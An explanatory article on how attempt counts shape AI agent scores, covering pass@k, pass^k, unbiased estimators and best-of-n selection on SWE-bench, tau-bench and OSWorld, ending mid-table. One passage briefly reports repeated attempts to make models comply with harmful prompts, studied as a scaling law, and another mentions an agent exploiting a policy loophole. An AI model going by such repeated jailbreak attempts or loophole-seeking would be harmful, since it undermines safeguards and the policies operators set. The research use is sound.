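# Pass@k, best-of-n selection and pass^k: how the number of attempts shapes reported AI agent success rates

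## How an agent is scored when it can try more than once

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or changing database records, and using the results to choose its next action. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check for success, and usually summarize the results as a single success rate. That rate depends on how many tries the agent had at each task and on who or what picked the try that counted. Pass@k treats a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. With best-of-n selection, a system makes n tries and submits one.

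Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely for the same runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks, reports that the model Kimi-K3, given 20 tries at each task, had a pass@20 of 93.89% and a pass^20 of 17.60%.

### Tasks, attempts and hidden graders

A task is a single test with a defined starting point and defined success criteria. An attempt is one complete run of an agent on one task from a fresh start; papers also call it a trial, rollout or sample. The agent consists of a model and its harness, or scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. For example, an agent may end a conversation by telling a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether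 a reservation exists in the database.

A grader decides whether an outcome counts as a success, and a hidden grader is one the agent cannot see while it works. Two benchmarks that use hidden graders come up often in the debate over multiple attempts.

SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on a subset of the problems in *SWE-bench* (2023), which took 2,294 problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these problems, and OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. The agent gets a project's code and the text of an issue, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs tests that the agent doesn't see. Some failed before the original human fix and should now pass, and others passed before and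 should still pass.

τ-bench (tau-bench, for "tool-agent-user") tests customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the company's written policy, and it can look up and change records. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the correct final state, which the benchmark's creators wrote down beforehand and kept from the agent.

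Hidden graders sometimes score solutions incorrectly. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function name that the issue text never mentioned. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, including some whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Such flaws probably matter more as the number of attempts grows, because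 each attempt is another chance to guess the required name or pass a weak test with a bad fix.

A grader can also fail an attempt that served the user well. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and was marked as failing, though Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer than the one the benchmark would accept.

### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

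A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so two runs should produce identical text.

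Repeated attempts at the same task can differ even at temperature 0. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) attribute this to rounding in the arithmetic, parallel processing, and the way servers group requests together, all of which can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In their runs of a coding model called DeepSWE-preview, the median point at which two attempts first differed was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0.

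Once two attempts differ, they tend to diverge further, because the model computes each new token from everything that came before. The effect is stronger in an agent than in a chatbot, since a different command brings back different information. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature 0, on an issue in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The issue asked for a new method in a class called Paginator. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were the same. At token 94 they split, with one run planning to search for the class and the other planning to check the source code. The first run then guessed which file to look in, inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the issue.

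It makes sense to think of an agent as having a probability of success on each task, which a single attempt tells us little about. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, includes three programming problems on which one sample from the model passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One attempt at each would most likely produce one success and two failures. The two failures would look alike, although the model solves one of those problems about one time in six and the other almost never.

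### Four scores for one task

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task and the hidden grader passes three of them.

| Score | What it measures | Result on this task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | the probability that one attempt succeeds | 60% |
| pass@5 | the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds | 100% |
| pass^5 | the probability that all five attempts succeed | 0% |
| selected score | the success rate of the attempts that a selector submits | 100% if it submits one of the three, otherwise 0% |

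A benchmark's score is the average of such results over all its tasks. When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. Some papers call pass@k "coverage". People usually read pass^k as "pass hat k", though *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short tutorial, prefers "pass power k".

The label pass@1 covers two practices. The 60% in the table comes from five attempts at the example task. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers on agents use pass@1 for the share of tasks solved when each is tried once. "Single-run score" is a clearer term for that figure. A single run of the example task would score either 100% or 0%, depending on which of the five attempts it happened to be. Much of this luck cancels out over hundreds of tasks, but some remains.

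A few recent benchmarks report several scores together. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives pass@3 as a sign of capability, pass@1 as the expected performance of a single run, and pass^3 as a sign of reliability. Reliability in this sense is narrower than consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "outcome consistency" to measure whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails when it repeats a task, so an agent that fails all five of its attempts is perfectly consistent even though its pass^5 is zero.

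### The selector has to work without the grader

The example agent earns full marks on pass@5 only because the hidden grader checks all five attempts and finds the correct ones. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples when the picker is "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". Someone using the agent would have to choose among the five attempts without that knowledge.

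Chen and colleagues gave the example of autocomplete, where a programmer types a description and the tool should offer a single completion before anyone has written tests for the code. A tool that generates several attempts then needs a selector, which is any method of picking one of them. A selector may run whatever tests are visible, take a majority vote, ask another model to judge, or use a model trained to score attempts. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler method, ranking the samples by the average probability that the model had assigned to its own tokens.

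Chen and colleagues' results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, show how much the score can depend on the selector. With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems. When the researchers generated 100 samples and submitted the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 100 passed gave 77.5%, so the selector achieved about a sixth of the gain possible with an oracle. These are old models and a crude selector, and later selectors may do far better, but any imperfect selector leaves a gap. A selector that picks at random gets the pass@1 rate on average, which is 60% in the five-attempt example, and a poor selector can do worse. When the researchers ranked samples by total probability instead of the average, the choice was sometimes slightly worse than a random pick.

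*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) uses two measures that differ in how many programs the system may submit. Under pass@k, it generates k programs and submits all of them to the hidden tests. Under 10@k, it still generates k programs but may submit only ten, so it has to filter them first. 10@k is still more generous than most uses of an agent, since a problem counts as solved if any one of the ten passes.

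Scores for an attempt selected from several often appear in the same table as single-attempt scores. According to SWE-bench's page, its Verified leaderboard includes everything from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. For comparing models, the page also has results in which every model runs in the same minimal harness.

### Where the scores came from

Scoring a program-writing system on whether it succeeds within a fixed number of tries goes back at least to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019). Their system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. It could compile a candidate program, run it on public tests and, if it failed, try another combination of translated lines. The researchers reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B trials. This rate was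 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with about a quarter when the system used only its first guess for every line.

A budget of tries suited this work. The aim was to make the search more efficient, so it made sense to measure the number of trials. Each failed candidate took only a moment of computing time, and 88.7% of failures during the search were compilation errors, which a compiler detects at once.

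Chen and colleagues credit Kulal and colleagues with pass@k and describe it as counting a problem as solved if any sample passes. The original set-up was stricter because the system had to output one final program, which was then run on hidden tests as well as the public ones. That is closer to what is now called best-of-n selection, with the public tests used to choose the program.

Chen and colleagues gave pass@k its standard form, including a formula that estimates it with less noise by using more than k samples. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and drew 200 samples per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They argued that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly imitates how programmers try things, run the tests and fix what breaks. Failed samples also did no harm, because each was a self-contained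 function run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment.

Unlike pass@1, pass@k with multiple attempts also rewards variety among them. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one small model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Tuning a system for pass@100 may therefore make each attempt less likely to succeed.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for a setting where these conditions do not hold. A customer-service agent issues refunds and cancels bookings, and these actions remain in effect after the attempt ends. If the agent wrongly cancels a customer's flight, it does not help the customer that another run would have got it right. In *τ-Bench*, the post presenting its benchmark, Sierra calls for agents that stay consistent "across millions of interactions".

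Sierra explains pass^8 as the chance that an agent resolves all eight cases of the same issue with eight different customers. The benchmark imitates this by repeating the task with a simulated customer who wants the same thing each time but words it differently. The k attempts in pass^k therefore represent k customers with the same problem, whereas in pass@k they represent k drafts from which one person can choose.

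### An agent that acts once

Anthropic advises developers to use pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users depend on consistency. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent that fails occasionally may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong.

Many agents fit neither description. An agent that handles a refund request at night, with no reviewer, makes one attempt, and its changes to the account are final. Whether it would have handled the next seven requests correctly doesn't matter to this customer. Pass@1 measures success on a single attempt, but it is an average over a benchmark's tasks, which may be easier or harder than this request, and it gives a harmless failure the same zero as a harmful one. The person who decides whether to let the agent run needs to know what a published score implies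 for a single unchecked attempt, often with little detail about how many attempts lie behind that score.

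## The mathematics of pass@k and pass^k

An agent's pass@k and pass^k depend on its chance of success on each task, so neither can be calculated from its average success rate alone. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. All k attempts then succeed with probability p^k. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging p^k over a benchmark's tasks gives pass^k, and averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k gives pass@k.

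In practice p is unknown, so an evaluator runs n attempts at a task, counts c successes, and estimates pass@k and pass^k from n and c.

### Estimating both scores from n attempts

The agent in the earlier example succeeded in three of five attempts. Those five attempts form ten pairs. Three of the pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. One pair contains two failures and the other nine contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 9/10, or 90%.

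The general formulas count groups of k attempts in the same way. C(n, k), read "n choose k", is the number of ways to pick k items out of n.

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of groups containing only successes, and C(n − c, k) is the number containing only failures. Each is zero if there are too few successes or failures, respectively, to fill a group. The evaluator applies the formula to each task and then averages over tasks. Chen and colleagues introduced the formula for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues later presented the formulas for pass@k and pass^k together.

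Both estimators are unbiased, which means that their average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation equals the true value. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) has a short proof for pass@k that also works for pass^k. The attempts in any group of k are independent, so they all succeed with probability p^k. The pass^k estimate is an average over all such groups, so its expected value is also p^k. The groups overlap, which makes their results correlated, but correlation doesn't change the expected value of an average. For pass@k, the argument is the same with "at least one succeeds" in place of "all succeed".

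The formulas need at least k attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer. The expected value of anything calculated from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k and pass^k for a task are polynomials of degree k. So no formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass^8 from five attempts.

### Why the shortcut overstates pass^k

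Estimating p by c/n and raising it to the power k can give a much higher estimate of pass^k than the formula above. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. The shortcut gives a pass^8 of 0.8^8, or 16.8%, while the formula gives C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%.

The two differ in whether the same attempt can be drawn more than once. If eight of the ten attempts are drawn one at a time without replacement, the first is a success with probability 8/10. If it is, the second is a success with probability 7/9, and so on down to 1/3 for the eighth. The probability that all eight are successes is the product of these, 1/45. The shortcut uses 8/10 at every step, as if each attempt were put back before the next draw. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point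 out that counting an old run again is not equivalent to obtaining a new one.

The shortcut's estimate is too high on average because a lucky evaluation raises it more than an unlucky one lowers it. The table gives the possible results of ten attempts when the true value of p is 0.8.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Probability of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
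| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |

The unbiased estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 16.8%, which is the true pass^8 when p is 0.8, while the shortcut averages 28.7%. For pass@k, the corresponding shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average.

The table also shows that 2.2% is a poor estimate for this particular agent. Agarwal and colleagues read it as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If p is 0.8, the natural guess after 8 successes in 10 attempts, that chance is 16.8%. Starting from the assumption that every value of p is equally likely gives 17.0%. The unbiased formula is useful for averaging over many tasks because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, while the shortcut's bias remains.

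### Noise when k is close to n

Some evaluators make exactly k attempts at each task. *Claw-Eval* (2026) calculates both pass@k and pass^k this way, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^n, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all n runs. These estimates are unbiased, but they discard information about how often the agent succeeds. With eight attempts, a task with seven successes scores zero on pass^8, the same as a task with none. One lucky success in eight attempts gives a task a pass@8 of 100%, whereas one success in 80 attempts gives an estimated pass@8 of 10%.

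Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for this noise. For a task with p = 0.8, the standard deviation of the pass^8 estimate (roughly its typical distance from the true value) is 37 percentage points with 8 attempts, 30 points with 10, and 8 points with 80. Averaging over 100 such tasks, with 8 attempts at each, would reduce the standard deviation to 3.7 points.

Results for single tasks or small groups of tasks still depend heavily on the outcomes of a few attempts. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on a refund task with each of several simulated personalities, and its pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. A pass^8 of 23% corresponds to 14 successes in 16 attempts and 50% corresponds to 15, so a single attempt accounts for the whole difference.

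When every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, putting the observed success rate into the noise formula gives an estimated error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu note that this doesn't prove that p is 1 or 0.

### Two agents with the same pass@1

Suppose agent A always solves six of a benchmark's ten tasks and never solves the other four, while agent B solves each task 60% of the time.

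| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |

More attempts don't help agent A, because it fails the same four tasks every time. Agent B almost always succeeds at least once in five attempts but rarely succeeds in all five.

These two agents are the extreme cases for a pass@1 of 60%. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which concerns the averages of convex functions, those whose graphs curve upwards. The graph of x^k between 0 and 1 is convex, so it never falls below any of its tangent lines. Let m be the average of p over the tasks, which is pass@1, and take the tangent at m. For every task,

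p^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (p − m)

Now average both sides over the tasks. The average of p − m is zero, so the last term disappears and

pass^k ≥ (pass@1)^k

Applying the same argument to the failure probabilities, 1 − p, shows that the average of (1 − p)^k is at least (1 − m)^k. Hence

pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k

For k above 1, the two sides are equal only when every task has the same p, as with agent B. Pass^k also can't exceed pass@1, and pass@k can't fall below it; agent A reaches both limits. So a pass@1 of 60% is compatible with a pass@5 anywhere from 60% to 99% and a pass^5 anywhere from 7.8% to 60%. The shortcut's bias comes from the same inequality, applied to variation in c/n between evaluations rather than in p between tasks.

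*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a hypothetical financial company that has measured a pass@1 of 72% for its refund agent and also tracks pass^5. With that pass@1, the bounds allow a pass^5 between 19% and 72%. Real agents usually fall between the extremes. GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25% on the shop tasks of Yao and colleagues. If all the tasks had been equally difficult for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

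Agents A and B are equally likely to succeed in one attempt at a task picked at random from the benchmark, but they are very different for someone who has a particular task in mind. That person could know from earlier results on the task whether agent A will succeed, whereas agent B has a 60% chance on every task. A table of success rates by task would show this difference, but pass@1 does not.

### How pass@k grows with k

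On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. If an agent solves a task half the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.1%. Averages over whole benchmarks often improve much more slowly. In several experiments they have followed a power law,

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When pass@k is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved, so each doubling of k cuts that share by about the same factor.

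Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how both patterns can hold at once. In one of their simplest cases, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so pass@k is 50% with one attempt, 90.9% with ten and 99.0% with a hundred. The agent soon solves the easier tasks, and nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks with p close to zero, so the shape of the distribution there determines how fast pass@k improves. They prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then.

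They tested the explanation on attempts by Pythia, a family of open language models, to solve 128 mathematics problems, and on repeated attempts to make commercial and open models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The average failure rates mostly followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt worked on it within the number of tries allowed, so there were no near-impossible prompts to slow the decline, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

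At large k, increases in pass@k come mostly from tasks that the agent rarely solves. A task with p = 0.001 has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts, so it counts almost fully towards pass@5000. Yet a single attempt fails 99.9% of the time, and finding a success among the 5,000 would require a good selector.

### Rankings that change with k

An agent can lead on pass@1 and trail on pass@2. Agent D, which solves each task half the time, has a lower pass@1 than agent A (50% against 60%) but a higher pass@2 (75% against 60%). Pass^k can also reverse a ranking. An agent that always solves five of the ten tasks and never solves the others has a lower pass@1 than agent B (50% against 60%) but a higher pass^2 (50% against 36%).

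The best setting for a single model can also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that different temperatures were best for pass@1 and pass@100. Training can also improve one score and leave another almost unchanged. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on feedback about its own attempts, using the business tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The fine-tuned model's pass@1 was higher in all five task scenarios, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. At k = 5 the two models' pass@k scores no longer differed significantly, and at k = 20 they were nearly the same. The fine-tuned model's pass^k was higher. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. That improvement benefits someone who runs the agent once, but it would barely show on a leaderboard of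 pass@20 scores.

### Intervals and alternatives

A published score is uncertain for two reasons. The attempts may have been lucky or unlucky, and the benchmark may contain easier or harder tasks than the ones the reader cares about. The framework of Milletarì and Kundu separates the two. With M tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the estimated pass@1 is

(variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M

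More attempts reduce the second term but not the first. In a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, the average score was 48.3% with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too small. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for the analysis of epigenomic data, avoids this mistake by averaging three attempts per task and calculating its intervals from the task averages. A reader interested only in the benchmark's own tasks can leave out the first term. Predicting performance on other tasks requires that term, which is often the larger of the two, and also requires assuming that the benchmark is a random sample of those tasks.

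Comparing two settings of the same agent is easier because both attempt the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* records whether each setting solved a task in every run, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two settings' results differ.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the single-attempt success rate, p. The method starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about p before any attempts, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every value of p as equally likely, the estimate after c successes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is 75% for 8 successes in 10. Ranking models by this estimate gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. The method also provides a credible interval, a range that contains the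 true rate with a stated probability and remains sensible when there are few attempts. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models whose true averages were 60.8% and 62.1%, it took about 199 attempts per question to be 95% confident of which was better.

Hariri and colleagues also tested how many attempts different scoring methods need to produce a stable ranking. They ran 11 models 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions and treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs as correct. On one competition, BrUMO 2025, their method needed about 27 attempts per question on average to reach that ranking and keep it, while the best version of pass@k needed about 49. On HMMT 2025, the figures were 44 and 70. This is good evidence that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model does best on a single attempt. But because the reference ranking was by pass@1,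 the result doesn't show that pass@k rankings are wrong for someone who will make eight attempts and can check them all.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates pass@k and pass^k from fewer attempts by fitting a smooth distribution, a mixture of up to four curves, to the success probabilities of all the tasks together. The fitted distribution gives either score for any k, including k larger than n. The estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased, because they depend on the true distribution having roughly the assumed shape. In tests on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, with ten attempts per task, the average error for pass^60 was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. When n was at least k, the counting formulas were more accurate, and the paper recommends them in that case. The method's uncertainty intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on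 a mathematics competition with 30 questions and five attempts at each. All the tests used exam-style questions, so the method's accuracy for agents is unknown.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* models what happens within an attempt. It sorts an agent's steps into a few states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, and estimates the probability of moving from each state to another or to final success or failure. This model, a Markov chain, can estimate how the chance of success would change if the agent could take more steps, which pass@k and pass^k can't do. The evidence so far comes from controlled sets of runs, and tests on actual runs from SWE-bench and τ-bench are still to come.

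### Attempts that share conditions

These calculations of pass@k and pass^k assume that attempts at a task are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluators for violating this assumption by using the number of test cases for a single program as the number of attempts in the formula, even though those test cases all check the same program.

Separate attempts can also depend on each other if they share conditions that affect the result. Suppose an agent relies on an online service and solves a task 90% of the time on days when the service works well and 30% of the time on days when it is slow. If the two kinds of day are equally common, its overall success rate is 60%. Five attempts on five unrelated days all succeed with probability 7.8%, and at least one succeeds with probability 99.0%. For five attempts on the same day, the probabilities are 29.6% and 91.6%. This is Jensen's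 inequality again, with days in place of tasks. Attempts on the same day tend to have similar results, so complete success and complete failure are both more common.

An evaluator who made all the attempts in one afternoon would find a success rate near 90% or near 30%. More attempts that afternoon would only narrow the confidence interval around a figure that is wrong for most purposes. Spreading the attempts over many days solves this problem for pass@1. Several attempts can still fall on the same day, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on the attempts being independent, but the confidence interval has to account for the shared days. For pass@k and pass^k, the evaluator also has to decide which conditions the k attempts should share. For example, eight customers who contact an agent during one outage are a different case from eight who contact it in different weeks.

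τ-bench computes pass^8 from repeated attempts at the same task, in which the simulated customers differ only in how they word the request. Eight real customers with the same problem would also have different accounts and orders. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent attempts to future work.

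## Experiments on choosing one answer from many attempts

Experiments on best-of-n selection measure how far a selector can raise the score from pass@1, the average score from picking an attempt at random, towards pass@n. With a fixed set of n attempts per task, no selector can score higher than pass@n, because it can't pick a correct attempt when all n are wrong.

### From many patches to one submission

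A coding agent that uses best-of-n selection on SWE-bench typically goes through these steps:

1. The system starts n containers, which are isolated copies of the project and the software it needs, and runs the agent once in each. Every attempt ends with a patch, a list of changes to the code.
2. It runs the project's existing tests on each patched copy and discards patches that break something. A model may also write new tests that should fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved.
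3. A majority vote, a model acting as judge or a trained critic picks one of the remaining patches.
4. The system submits that patch, and the hidden grader checks it.

Systems vary in how much they rely on tests to choose a patch, from not at all to almost entirely. Tests give direct evidence of what a patch does, but a project's existing tests often miss the fault described in the issue, so wrong patches can pass them. Model-written tests can target the fault, but a model that has misread the issue may make the same mistake in both its test and its patch. Tests also can't distinguish between candidates that produce the same results on them. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* addresses this problem for programming contests, where random inputs rarely expose the bugs in wrong programs. Its system compares how the candidates behave and designs inputs that are likely to reveal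 errors. This improved results by up to 10–15% on five benchmarks.

A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it works when the agent's most common answer is correct. If an agent gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 50%, extra attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Voting is easiest when answers are short, such as numbers. Two correct patches may share hardly any lines, so a program can't just count identical ones. In *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025), the coding-tool company Augment describes giving OpenAI's o1 model the issue and a list of patches and asking it to pick the majority solution. Augment found that giving o1 more context didn't help.

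A judge is a general language model that reads the attempts and picks one. A critic is a model trained on attempts with known results to predict whether a new attempt succeeded. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a critic for the open-source coding agent OpenHands. The developers ran the agent on training tasks and gave the last step of each attempt a reward of 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. Each earlier step got 0.99 times the reward of the step after it, so a step 50 places before the end of a successful attempt got about 0.61. The critic, a version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, learned to predict these rewards. Wang found the trained critic more effective than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts.

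### Early results on SWE-bench

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Brown and colleagues argued that where a program can check answers automatically, as in coding, higher coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) directly improves performance. This is true for someone who has the final tests, but on SWE-bench only the grader has them, so the 56% is a pass@250 score.

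*CodeMonkeys*, from January 2025, used a selector instead of the hidden tests to choose among attempts. The system produced ten candidate patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and in each attempt the model revised a patch and a test script together. A vote based on the model-written tests narrowed the candidates, and the model then chose one in a further multi-step run. At least one candidate was correct for 69.8% of the issues, and the selected patch was correct for about 57% (57.7% according to the project's page, 57.4% according to the paper). For roughly one issue in eight, the system had a correct patch but submitted a wrong one. The run cost $2,292, or about $4.60 per issue.

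Using a critic to choose among attempts raised OpenHands' score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. Wang describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of points. Augment's system scored 65.4%, and the company reported a gain of 3–8% from combining attempts.

Further gains of this kind soon require many more attempts. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that an earlier model, Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, scored 37.0% on SWE-bench Verified when a selector chose from 80 attempts per issue, 40.0% with 160 and 41.0% with 500, so the last 340 attempts added one percentage point.

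### Tournaments between attempts

*Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout tournament to choose among 16 attempts. A model first writes a short structured summary of each attempt, covering what the agent tried, what worked and what failed. The same model then compares the summaries in pairs, voting eight times on each pair. The winner of each pair advances, and one attempt remains after four rounds.

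Comparing summaries of the attempts worked better than comparing full records, which are long and full of irrelevant output. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, a series of pairwise comparisons worked better than comparing attempts in groups of four or eight, or all 16 at once. More votes per pair also helped, but going beyond eight votes added little.

The best-known result from this work is Claude Opus 4.5's increase from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which came from both selection and a second round of attempts. Kim and colleagues used a tournament to reduce the first 16 attempts to four, then gave the agent summaries of those four and had it make 16 new attempts in fresh containers. The new attempts succeeded 76.0% of the time on average. A second tournament chose one of them to submit, adding 1.6 points. The final score therefore required 32 attempts in total.

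Sharing notes made the agent both succeed and fail more consistently. The number of issues that Opus 4.5 solved in all 16 attempts rose from 209 to 350, and pass@1 rose too. But the number it never solved also rose, from 73 to 94, which lowered pass@16 from 85.4% to 81.2%. New attempts succeeded 99.2% of the time when all four summaries described successful attempts and 0.1% of the time when none did.

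Used alone, the tournament raised average scores by about 5–6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8–12 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. On SWE-bench, selection could help with only 218 of the 500 issues for Opus 4.5, because the model solved 209 in every attempt and 73 in none.

In mixed pairs, where one attempt was correct and the other wrong, Opus 4.5 as judge picked the correct one 67% of the time in the first tournament, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy fell from 69% in the opening round to 56% in the last, probably because the easy comparisons came early. On Terminal-Bench it was right 78% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench attempts are easier to judge because command output shows fairly directly whether a step worked, while judging a patch requires predicting how small differences in the code will affect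 hidden test results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its own second-round attempts on SWE-bench, it was right in only 48% of mixed pairs, and the final tournament added less than half a point.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A self-verification tournament among five attempts raised the Super model's score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. With three attempts, the gains on versions of SWE-bench were only 1.1 to 2.4 points. Having fewer attempts to choose from may partly explain these smaller gains.

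### Choosing among attempts at desktop tasks

An agent that operates a desktop computer produces a long series of screenshots and clicks, which is harder to compare than a patch. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested a selector called Behavior Judge on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary Linux applications. For each action, a model compares the screen before and after and describes what changed. For example, it might record that a click on the Save button had no effect, even though the agent continued as if the click had worked. A judge then uses the descriptions from all the attempts to pick one attempt.

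Using a judge to compare descriptions of the changes made in ten attempts per task raised the success rate of the researchers' agent, Agent S3, from 62.6% to 69.9% with GPT-5 and from 49.8% to 60.2% with the smaller GPT-5 Mini. WebJudge, an existing judge that scored each attempt separately from 1 to 5, achieved 50.4% with ten GPT-5 Mini attempts. Descriptions of changes also worked better than screenshots alone (56.0%) or a brief summary of each attempt (55.0%).

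The next table compares scores after selection with pass@n where Kim and colleagues or Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured both. The last column gives the selector's gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Agent's model and benchmark | Attempts | pass@1 | Selected score | pass@n | Share of possible gain |
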